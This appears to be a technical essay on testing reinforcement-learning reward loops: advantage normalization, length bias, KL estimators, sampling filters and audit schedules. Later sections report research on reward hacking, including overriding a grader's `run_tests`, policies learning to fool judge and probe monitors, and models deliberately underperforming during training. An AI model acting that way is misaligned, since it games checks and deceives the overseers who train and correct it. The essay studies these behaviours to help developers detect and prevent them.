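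| The same scores with 5 added to each | No change | The code doesn't subtract the group mean properly |
| The same scores multiplied by 10 | No change with the division, ten times larger without it | The code uses a different formula from the one intended |
| Passes and failures swapped | Every sign reverses | The code treats high and low scores differently |
| Any mixed group, with the division | Advantages add up to 0 and their squares to 7 | A different standard deviation (the squares add up to 8 if the code divides by the group size) |
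| Two tasks in one batch, one with all passes and one with all failures | Every advantage is 0 | The code compares rollouts from different tasks |
| One score of −1,000,000 and seven between 0 and 1 | −2.47 for the first, about +0.35 for each of the others | The code clips scores or skips the division |

Most software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the results can differ slightly from these values.

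A formula that passes the multiplication test can turn noise in a judge's scores into a full-strength training signal. If the judge gives seven answers 0.50 and one answer 0.51, the last answer gets about +2.47, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0, even if the 0.01 difference is only noise.

### How one extreme score hides the others

The last test in the table works because a normalized advantage has a maximum size. Let e₁ be the distance of one score from the group mean. All the distances add up to zero, so the other K − 1 must add up to −e₁. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when they are all equal, at −e₁/(K − 1) each. The squares of all K distances add up to (K − 1)s², where s is the standard deviation, so

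$$(K-1)s^2 \;\ge\; e_1^2 + \frac{e_1^2}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,e_1^2
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{|e_1|}{s} \le \frac{K-1}{\sqrt K}$$

For a group of eight, the limit is 2.47. As one score falls, the differences among the other seven become negligible next to the standard deviation, and each of their advantages approaches 1/√K, or 0.35. Even a penalty of a million therefore can't push the penalized rollout's advantage below −2.47, and it reinforces the other seven rollouts almost equally, including any hacks that nobody caught.

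Li and colleagues show how a reasonable design can run into this limit. In Countdown-Code, a pass scores 1.2 and a well-formed answer that fails scores 0.2. They wanted to subtract 2 from the score of a caught hack, which would put it at −0.8, below an ordinary failure. If caught hacks also scored 0.2, a group of four hacks and four failures would give no signal against hacking. But the training loop checked only 28% of passes. The standard remedy, inverse-propensity weighting, divides the correction by the probability of a check, so that the average score is the same as if the loop had checked every pass. This changes the correction from −2 to about −7.14, so a caught hack scores about −5.94.

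Suppose the loop catches one of the four hacks. After normalization, the caught hack gets −2.42, the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each, and the honest failures get +0.17 each. Li and colleagues add up the hacks' advantages, divide by the group size, and average over the number of hacks the loop might catch. This gives +0.016, compared with −0.468 if the loop checks every pass. The corrected scores are right on average, but the normalized signal no longer discourages hacking. If normalization leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the result is −0.25 whether the loop checks some passes or all of them. In one training run of each version, hacking levelled off at 19% of rollouts with that division and fell below 1% without it.

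### Hard tasks, easy tasks and the group mean

With eight rollouts, the group mean is a rough estimate of the policy's true pass rate. Suppose the policy solves a task 1% of the time. About 92% of its groups contain no pass and give no signal. In the others, the mean is at least 0.125. Before any division, a lone pass gets +0.875 and each failure in its group gets −0.125. Using the true pass rate instead of the mean would give +0.99 and −0.01.

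*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that, among groups that give a signal, the average advantage is too low on tasks the policy solves less than half the time and too high on tasks it solves more often. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. The paper concludes that the policy learns too little from hard tasks and too much from easy ones.

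The theorem doesn't establish that conclusion because it applies only to groups that give a signal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this condition, but Gupta and Joshi leave it out when they summarize the theorem. The other groups contribute zero, and when they are included, a failure on the 1% task gets about −0.009 on average. This is seven eighths of the value it would get if the true pass rate were used in place of the group mean. The same factor applies to passes and to every other task, so without the division it only makes the update slightly smaller. The factor arises because the mean includes each rollout's own score. RLOO removes it by comparing each rollout with the mean of the other seven.

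Yang and colleagues also report that giving more weight to hard tasks improved results on five maths benchmarks. That is a reason to try the method, but the extra weight could help even if there were no bias to correct.

### Why wrong answers can grow longer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and many researchers took this as a sign that its reasoning was developing. Liu and colleagues argue that part of such growth may come from how GRPO averages over tokens. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, then divides the answer's contribution by its length.

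Suppose a batch contains two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each with an advantage of −1. Lambert describes three ways to average, which give these pushes per token:

| Averaging method | Token in the 100-token answer | Token in the 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer, then across answers (GRPO) | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch (DAPO, another variant) | −0.0009 | −0.0009 |
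| Divide by a fixed length, here 1,000 (Dr. GRPO) | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage and one is ten times as long, GRPO penalizes each token of the longer answer a tenth as much. This biases the policy toward longer wrong answers. For right answers, the advantage is positive, so the bias favours shorter ones.

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", is Liu and colleagues' correction. It divides by a constant instead of each answer's length, and it drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both methods. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward began rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, this comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from changing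 the length divisor.

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), GRPO produced shorter answers than DAPO. This is compatible with GRPO's length bias, which shortens right answers and lengthens wrong ones, so its effect on average length depends on the mix of the two. A plot of average length can therefore miss the bias, and developers should plot the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

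Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm, whose published formula has no division by answer length. All five divided by it. A small test on the code would have revealed this, though reading the formula would not. Lambert's version of the test uses two answers of 4 and 7 tokens with equal advantages and inspects the gradient at each token. Averaging within each answer gives 0.25 for tokens in the shorter answer and 0.14 for those in the longer one, while the other two methods give equal values. The test should use the same batching as the real run, because many systems add up gradients over several small batches before each update, and Lambert notes that this can reverse the balance between short and long answers.

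### A correct penalty with the wrong gradient

The KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting model, is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the policy's own outputs y, of the log ratio between the output's probability under the policy π and under the starting model π_ref:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

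Nobody can compute the KL divergence over every possible answer, so the software estimates it from samples. With r = π_ref(y)/π(y), the two most common estimators are K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r. Both equal the KL divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

The problem arises when the software uses the estimate to update the policy. It can either subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a constant, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. A change in the policy alters both the log ratio of each answer and how often each answer appears. Differentiating the estimate accounts only for the change in log ratios, while subtracting it from the reward accounts only for the change in how often answers appear.

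To see the difference, consider a model with two possible answers. Suppose the starting model says "yes" half the time and the policy now says it 80% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.19, and its slope with respect to the probability of "yes" is +1.39, so a correct penalty pushes that probability back down. The table compares each arrangement's slope in this example with the results that *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports from using it to train language models on maths.

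| Estimator and place | Slope in the example (correct value +1.39) | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +1.39 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.49 | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | +1.88 | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient but has no effect on average. Putting K3 in the reward pushes this policy further from its starting point, which the penalty is meant to prevent. All four arrangements would pass a test that compared the estimates with the true divergence, so a tester needs to check the gradient, on a case small enough to solve exactly.

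GRPO normally puts K3 in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove that this gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref, π). Both divergences pull the policy towards the starting model, but they lead to different policies when combined with a reward. The difference hardly mattered when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and it stayed close to its starting point. When they trained a model of the same size to imitate a much larger one, K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence.

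They also show that differentiating half the squared log ratio gives the right gradient, even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence. For long answers, even a correct gradient at each token is incomplete if it leaves out how early tokens affect later ones.

Shah and colleagues found that putting K1 in the reward also produced better models, both on maths and on science questions outside the training task. This applies when the policy being updated also generates the rollouts. When an older version of the policy generates them, none of the four arrangements gives an unbiased gradient, though a KL penalty can still help keep training stable.

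Some recipes avoid the problem by dropping the penalty. Liu and colleagues justify this by saying that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate as the policy drifts, but a policy can drift towards wrong answers that a faulty rule accepts.

### When several rewards share one normalization

Developers often add rewards together, such as one for a right answer and one for a correct format. Normalizing the total can hide which of them a rollout earned. In Countdown-Code, malformed output scores 0, well-formed output 0.2, and a pass 1.2. If seven rollouts are malformed and the eighth is well-formed but wrong, the eighth gets +2.47 after normalization. It would also get +2.47 if it were right, because normalizing this group removes the difference between 0.2 and 1.2.

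Different scales cause another problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a pleasing style earns 10, and two of the eight rollouts fall into each combination:

| Rollout | Total score | Advantage from the total | Sum of separately normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with style | 11 | +1.02 | +1.87 |
| Wrong, with style | 10 | +0.84 | 0 |
| Right, without style | 1 | −0.84 | 0 |
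| Wrong, without style | 0 | −1.02 | −1.87 |

Here the update favours stylish wrong answers over plain right ones even if every score is correct. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them gives the two rewards equal influence in this group, but it also discards the developer's intended weights, so any weights have to be applied after normalization. It also gives a nearly constant reward the same strength as an informative one. For example, a format bonus earned by only one rollout is worth +2.47 by itself.

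A tester can catch both problems by changing one reward at a time and checking that the advantages respond. Plotting each reward separately also helps, because a rising total may come entirely from the easier one.

### Correcting for known verifier errors

If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, it seems natural to repair the scores before training. With random errors, wrong answers average ρ⁺, the false-positive rate, and right ones average J more, so the corrected score

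$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

averages 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. With ρ⁺ at 20% and J at 0.7, a score of 1 becomes 1.14 and a score of 0 becomes −0.29.

GRPO's normalization then cancels the correction, which subtracts a constant from every score and divides the result by a constant. The only passing response in a group therefore still gets +2.47. This is why the methods that Gupta and Joshi survey apply their corrections after normalization.

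Two kinds of correction adjust the training signal for a verifier's errors. A backward correction needs both error rates and becomes noisy when J is small, because it divides by J. A forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the verifier's rejections to a small second model. When researchers planted false negatives that depended on an answer's format, the forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. Gains were smaller when the errors came from real verifiers. One study found gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward, and another found gains of up to 6.7 points with learned reward models.

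Both corrections assume that errors are random. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers even when given the true noise rate, perhaps because one average rate can't repair a signal that is reversed only on questions with a bad reference. Nobody has tested either method against an exploitable false positive. I expect trouble there too, because the error rate rises as the policy learns the trigger, so estimates from earlier in training soon go out of date.

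Moving the correction after normalization also solves the problem of the extreme penalty. Li and colleagues tested a method from a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman. When the loop checks a group, the method computes the group's advantages twice, once from the original scores and once from fully checked ones. It subtracts the original advantages from the checked ones, divides the difference by q, the probability that the loop checks a group, and adds the result to the original advantages. On average, this gives the same advantages as checking every group, as long as the software doesn't normalize them again.

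In Countdown-Code, the method reduced hacking to 0.4–2.2% of rollouts late in training. But across three seeds, its models scored 8 to 11.5 points lower on held-out problems than models trained with a biased but less noisy correction on the same checking budget. Checking every pass brought scores within about two points of the biased correction, so the loss came from the randomness of the estimate and how the method allocated its checks, rather than from the update it was estimating.

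## Testing which samples are trained on and which are checked

Even with a sound formula, a reward loop learns only from the rollouts that reach the update, and a developer sees the verifier's mistakes only in the rollouts that someone checks. The sampling schedule consists of three choices:

- which tasks the loop draws
- which rollouts reach the update
- which rollouts receive the costly reference check

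A poor choice can raise the share of false positives in the training signal without any change to the verifier.

### Filters that drop uniform groups

When every rollout in a group passes, or every one fails, all the advantages are zero. As the policy improves, more groups pass outright, so fewer tasks in each batch contribute to the update and the updates get noisier. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, addresses this with dynamic sampling. The loop draws more tasks than it needs, discards every group whose rollouts all pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. In DAPO's experiment, training reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling.

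Later results vary more. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a maths model for Chinese schools, reports generating up to three to nine times more samples per batch. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, the filter increased the time per step by over 25% and held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that on hard tasks the filter multiplies the average advantage of wrong answers far more than that of right ones. The arithmetic is correct, but these averages are a poor guide to the update because the filter doesn't change any rollout's advantage. It removes wrong answers whose advantage was zero, which makes the average for the remaining ones larger. The positive and negative advantages still cancel within each surviving group.

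False positives are a more serious problem. Suppose the policy can't solve a task, and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers at random. The verifier rejects all 16 rollouts in a group with probability 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%, so the filter keeps the group about 28% of the time. Every pass in a group it keeps is a false positive, so training rewards only wrong answers on this task. If only one rollout passes, it gets an advantage of +3.75.

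The effect on a whole dataset can be large. Suppose the loop draws 1,000 tasks, and the policy always solves 500 of them and never solves the other 500. Suppose also that the verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1,000 | 138 |
| Right answers rewarded | 8,000 | 0 |
| Wrong answers rewarded | 160 | 160 |
| Share of wrong answers that earn a reward | 2% | 7% |
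| Share of rewarded answers that are wrong | 2% | 100% |

The filter didn't create these errors. Without it, the 8,000 right answers would have had an advantage of zero, and the same 160 false positives would have supplied all the positive signal. But the filter refills the batch with more groups of the same kind, so these groups now take the place of hundreds that would have contributed nothing to the update.

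A tester can save a batch before filtering, run the reference check on samples from before and after the filter, and compare the false-positive rates. This is useful even in a training loop without a filter, because groups with uniform rewards contribute no reward signal there either. The tester should also check some of the discarded groups. If all 16 rollouts in a group hack the task, the filter removes the group, and the false-positive rate in the remaining data can fall while hacking spreads.

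### Harder tasks leave more room for hacks

The filter also changes which tasks the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the filter discards most groups on very hard and very easy tasks, leaving mostly tasks of medium difficulty. The paper's own method gives harder tasks more rollouts, which makes both rare successes and rare false positives more likely to appear. With 64 rollouts instead of 16, the group on the unsolvable task would contain at least one pass 73% of the time.

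Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, directly tested the effect of difficulty. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with a loophole in the grading. The grader calls a function named `run_tests`, which a program can replace by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt names the function but doesn't mention the loophole.

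Wong and colleagues made three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems. All ten runs on the hardest set ended in reward hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. They suggest that frequent right answers give the policy something to learn other than hacking. Extending the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps changed the results only slightly, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some of the hacking, not just delayed it.

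Easier tasks are not a complete remedy, since six runs still hacked, and a developer usually wants the model to learn the hard ones.

### Why the loop needs an outside check

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a loop's own records can't reveal its false positives. Two versions of the same run can have identical verdicts even if every answer the verifier accepts is right in one version and some are wrong in the other. The rewards, updates and logs are then identical too, so an alarm based on those logs must go off equally often in both versions.

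The proof assumes that the alarm has no other information about which answers are correct. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the log readers described earlier, which can use the content of the task to recognise a fake `run_tests`. It rules out only a purely statistical alarm that works for every possible verifier error. By the same argument, no correction based on the records alone is guaranteed to reduce hacking without also reducing correct answers. Moya and colleagues show that checking only some of the accepted answers can be enough, if the resulting correction outweighs the verifier's push towards errors.

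### Checking the groups with the fewest passes

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues ask which answers to check when the budget is limited. They use the ordinary verifier as the weak check and the reference check as the strong one. They use Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment and Countdown-Code, in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26, a correct answer is 3 × 7 + 5. A policy that hacks the task might instead write 3 + 5 + 7 and change the target in its own solution file to 15.

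| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Weak check | The problem's tests, or the program's own `run_tests` if it defines one | A test of the solution file, including the target written there |
| Strong check | The problem's real tests | The expression against the original numbers and target |
| Score for a pass and a well-formed failure | 3.5 and 0.5 | 1.2 and 0.2 |
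| Rollouts per group | 16 | 8 |
| Share of passes checked | 33% | 28% |
| Hacks when the experiment began | 24.2% of rollouts | 25.4% of rollouts |

The method checks whole groups in a batch, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. It uses this order because, as the previous section showed, a hack's advantage is largest when few other rollouts pass.

Suppose all k passes in a group of K are hacks. Checking them costs k labels (a label is one verdict from the strong check), and a suitable penalty turns each hack's advantage from +A into −A. Each label therefore changes one advantage by 2A. If hₖ is the probability that the passes are all hacks rather than all correct, the expected value of a label, averaged over the group, is

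$$d_k = \frac{2h_k}{K}\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

The square root shrinks as k grows, so the best labels are in groups with few passes, unless hacks are much more common in groups with many. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that choose whole groups by pass count and give every caught hack the same score. In their blog post, Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman favour groups with many passes because they aim to estimate the corrected signal precisely.

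### A penalty that reverses the push

The calculation depends on the score that a caught hack receives. Because scoring it as an ordinary failure gives no signal in a group without right answers, Li and colleagues reflect the pass score a about the failure score b, which gives 2b − a, or −2.5 in LeetCode. For a group of 16 with four hacks and twelve failures, the possibilities are:

| Score for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
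|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (unchecked) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

The reflected score exactly reverses the original push. It also makes the honest failures more likely, although they are wrong too.

At every training step, the loop checked the eight LeetCode groups with the fewest passes. Hacks made up 46% of rollouts in the last ten steps when caught hacks were scored as failures, compared with 0.04% when they got the reflected score. Scoring caught hacks as failures didn't reliably work even when the loop checked every pass, and left hacking at 1%, 8% and 21% in three later runs. Some correct answers also define their own `run_tests`, and because they keep their full reward, training still reinforces this behavior.

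### Results against random checks

The main LeetCode comparison used the reflected score throughout and changed only which passes the loop checked. Each run lasted 40 steps.

| Passes checked | Hacking in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53% |
| Single passes at random (three runs) | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups in random order (three runs) | 36% to 52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first (three runs) | 0% to 0.2% |

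Checking the groups with the fewest passes first removed hacking within about ten steps. It also used 53% as many labels as checking in random order, because the label budget is a share of the passes, and there are fewer passes once the hacks disappear. In the one random-order run on Countdown-Code, hacking ended at 50%, compared with 0.08% for the ordered checks.

The two LeetCode policies solved about the same number of held-out problems, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between them. After training with random-order checks, 84% to 95% of rollouts in the last ten steps defined their own tests, including nearly all of the correct rollouts. On Countdown-Code, the policy trained with ordered checks solved 5.3 percentage points more of the held-out problems.

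On Countdown-Code, the ordered checks used 28% as many labels as checking every pass, with similar held-out accuracy. On LeetCode, checking 20% of passes was enough to suppress hacking, but when the loop checked 10%, hacking ended at 40% and 45% in two runs. Li and colleagues had to adapt Moya and colleagues' correction for their optimizer, and the adapted version left hacking at 65% on Countdown-Code. The adaptation lost the original method's guarantees, so this result is weak evidence against the original.

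### Predicting the outcome before training

Li and colleagues also tried to predict whether a given checking scheme would work. They took about 1,000 tasks, sampled groups from the starting policy, applied the scheme and added up the advantages that remained on the hacks:

$$J = \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hacks}} A_i$$

The update should make hacks less common if J is negative and more common if J is positive. A prediction counted as correct if hacking ended below 2% when J was negative, or at 10% or more when J was positive. The predictions were correct in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 where the prediction was recorded in advance. The other three ended with hacking between 2% and 10%.

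A developer could compute J before paying for a training run. But many of the 39 runs repeat similar schemes in the same two environments, and Li and colleagues did not compare J with a simpler predictor. The size of J is also a poor guide to how much hacking will occur. One scheme made J more negative than the ordered checks did, yet it ended with 48% hacking in a pilot, against 31% for the ordered checks.

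All of this assumes that the strong check is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. If it has a blind spot, the hacks it misses keep their full reward while the loop penalises the others, so training favours the missed hacks. Wrong rejections would also do harm. The checks begin with lone passes, many of which come from hard tasks, and wrongly rejecting a rare right answer there would change its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. Li and colleagues' strong checks took so little computation that they could have run them on every rollout. They haven't tested the method with a fallible check, with one that takes too much computation to run on every rollout, or in runs longer than 40 steps.

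### Penalising flagged rollouts or removing them

Many developers have only a monitor that guesses which rollouts are hacks. The training loop can then lower a flagged rollout's score or leave the rollout out of the update. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier version of Wong and colleagues' work, compared these two options in the LeetCode environment, with three runs of each. The penalty cancelled the 3 points for passing the tests, so a caught hack scored 0.5, the same as a rollout that failed the tests without hacking.

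With a perfect monitor, penalties and removal both worked, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The hacking rate stayed at about 0% with penalties. With removal, it was 0.9% and rising slowly in some runs, probably because correct answers that redefined `run_tests` stayed in the training data.

When monitors made mistakes, penalising the rollouts they flagged suppressed hacking better than removing them, but harmed coding more. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with removal and one with penalties. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with removal were about 2.3 points better at solving problems. Wrongly removing a rollout only shrinks the batch, but wrongly penalising one trains the policy to avoid good code.

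Each method also has its own way of failing. If the monitor flags most of the batch, removal leaves so few rollouts that the hacks it missed dominate the update. A penalty fails when hacking still pays on average. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack scores

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

which beats the 0.5 for an honest failure. On a problem that the policy can't solve, hacking is therefore still the better choice. Li and colleagues' score of −2.5 for a caught hack would lower the average to −1.9.

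### When the policy learns to fool the monitor

A heavier penalty is safe only if the policy can't learn to avoid detection. Wong and colleagues' 2026 version tested this with ten runs per arrangement, each up to 400 steps. One monitor was a judge that read the answer, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The policy still hacked in most runs with an ordinary penalty based on either monitor. Simulated monitors that made random errors, with an accuracy of 70% or 90%, did as well as the real ones or better, although the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors give the policy no pattern to exploit, as in the experiments with faulty verifiers.

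In runs with the judge, the policy learned to make its hacks look legitimate. It added explanations after the code in 29% of hacks, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. The same tricks worked on judges not used in training. In the first three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. This is direct evidence that a panel of judges can share the weaknesses a policy learns to exploit.

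When trained against the probe, the policy first used hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start. Later, the policy's activations shifted so that the probe gave hacks lower scores. Removing flagged rollouts prevented this shift, though in some runs the policy still hacked by exploiting the probe's original mistakes. When the policy was trained against the judge, removing flagged rollouts had no advantage.

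Wong and colleagues now recommend removal rather than a penalty for probes, although hacking stayed extremely rare in all three runs with a probe and a penalty in the 2025 version. The difference may arise because the earlier probe was trained on examples of the same kind of loophole, while the later one was trained on other datasets. A probe trained on hacks from the later study's own environment also suppressed hacking, but the activations still shifted on new random seeds.

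The right size of penalty therefore depends on how easily the policy can fool the check. Li and colleagues could use a severe penalty because they ran the real tests, which are hard to fool. Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties reduced hacking, but when they doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers.

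They then combined easier tasks, a lower threshold for flagging, and either a better judge or removal of samples the probe flagged. In a medical chat environment that partly rewarded agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, this reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing environment, where the hack was inventing facts, the judge lowered hacking by 86 points and the probe by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training.

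A developer can also use the strong check before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced that environment, removed every hack from the example solutions used for earlier fine-tuning, and hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. This filtering requires checking a fixed set of examples once, but it can't prevent hacks that the policy discovers later.

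### Models that hold back while the loop samples them

The developer sets the schedule, but the policy generates the samples, so a model that understood its situation could affect its own training by avoiding certain behaviour whenever the loop samples from it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as strategically altering exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. Unlike a reward hack, which earns reward that it shouldn't, exploration hacking usually means giving up reward that the model could earn.

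The formal definition has two conditions. First, on a substantial share of the training tasks, the policy almost never produces the behaviour that the developer wants to reinforce. Second, the policy is capable of that behaviour, which can be shown by bringing it out with a similar prompt or a small change to the policy's parameters. Without the second condition, every task that was too hard for the policy would count.

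If the model fails on purpose in every rollout, all the rollouts in the group score the same and the reward curve stays flat, as it would for a model that lacked the ability. The model could also explore enough for the reward to rise but steer training towards a mediocre result. Or it could earn a high reward while avoiding the behaviour the developer wanted to instil.

The evidence that reinforcement learning can fail in this way comes from models that Jang and colleagues trained to underperform. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to write subtly faulty code whenever a task imported a software package common in safety evaluations. It passed about 20% of the tests on those tasks and 65% on the same kind of task without the package. Reinforcement learning barely raised the 20% pass rate. A model with less of this fine-tuning did recover, and so did one that was only prompted to underperform,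 within 100 steps on KernelBench.

Jang and colleagues also asked leading models what they would do in a simulated training run, without training them. When the prompt included an explanation of the training and a strategy for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to 58 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt included only the fact that the model was in training, exploration hacking was rare. In another test, 12 models could read about the training in files, and a judge classified 18% to 23% of their responses as exploration hacking, depending on how much detail the files contained. Many models reasoned about the training but didn't act on it.

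In *Propensities Please* (2026), Kimi K2.6 deliberately underperformed on 43% of data-analysis questions when a note described high scores as a sign of danger, and on none without the note. This makes strategic underperformance by current models plausible, but the result comes from an evaluation, and the model wasn't trying to control a training update.

There is good evidence that a model built to hold back can resist some training methods, but little evidence that any model does so unprompted in a real training run. Jang and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour could arise by itself, and the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, also lists this as an open question.

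Jang and colleagues' trained models were fairly easy to detect. A monitor given only their code and a short justification could distinguish them from smaller models whose failures were genuine. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the parameters that fine-tuning had changed also helped reveal them, because it temporarily raised scores on tasks where the model was underperforming on purpose, while scores on ordinary tasks only fell. Fine-tuning on correct examples restored the hidden coding ability within about 100 steps. But these models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned it through narrow fine-tuning, so a model that learned it in another way might be harder to detect.

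AISI suggests estimating how much reward a policy should find through exploration by sampling many answers from a trusted model and keeping the best. A policy that falls well short of that estimate needs investigation, starting with the tasks on which every rollout fails. DAPO's filter discards the rollouts for those tasks before the update, so developers who use it should keep a record of the tasks, reword some of the prompts to remove signs of training or evaluation, and check whether the policy can then solve the tasks.

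## Testing the update procedure

A sound advantage on a well-chosen rollout still has to change the model in the right way. The update procedure does this in four steps:

1. The trainer computes a probability ratio for each token: its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout.
2. Clipping stops the update from pushing a token any further once its ratio has moved too far from 1, usually by 20%, in the direction that the advantage favours.
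3. The optimizer turns the gradient (the direction in which each parameter should move) into new parameter values, and the learning rate sets the size of the change.
4. The system copies the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, so that the next batch comes from the updated policy.

The obvious test is to train a model and see whether it improves. But some models improve even when the reward is meaningless.

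### Random rewards that raise the score

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found, as mentioned earlier, that GRPO training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding only the format raised it by 13.8 points, and rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1. These spurious rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

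Researchers have offered three explanations: clipping, leaked test problems, and the strength of the model.

Shao and colleagues favour clipping as the explanation. Random rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, so without clipping the changes cancel on average. Clipping makes them uneven. If a token starts at a probability of 0.5, clipping blocks further increases above 0.6 and further decreases below 0.4, so the probability tends to return to that range. But Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the upper limit for a token that starts at 0.85 is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can only push that token's probability up, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in Python code without running it, and the share of its answers that do this rose from 65% to over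 90%.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards by training the same model with clipping turned off. The model still often improved, and some runs with clipping got worse. In the runs with clipping, it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped signal is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because random updates cancel over many steps while even a small bias in one direction adds up. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) also reports gains with clipping turned off, but it rewarded format and length rather than assigning rewards at random.

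Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen's training data included problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark newer than the model, Qwen's rate was zero. They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards produced only small, unstable gains that faded on longer problems.

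The starting score was also misleadingly low, because Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 inside the official chat template. Much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores in several papers with official or standardized evaluations to find such discrepancies, and they list *Spurious Rewards* first. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the model. However, it treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

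Chen and colleagues instead point to the strength of the model. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards have few to reinforce by accident. In their experiments a distilled Llama model (one trained on a stronger model's answers) improved under random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. But they acknowledge that the Llama model's base and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their formula for the harm also doesn't single out strong models. If n of G rollouts are right, random rewards remove on average

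$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

of the advantage that correct rewards would have given the right answers. With 16 rollouts, this is 1.75 when 14 are right and also 1.75 when only two are.

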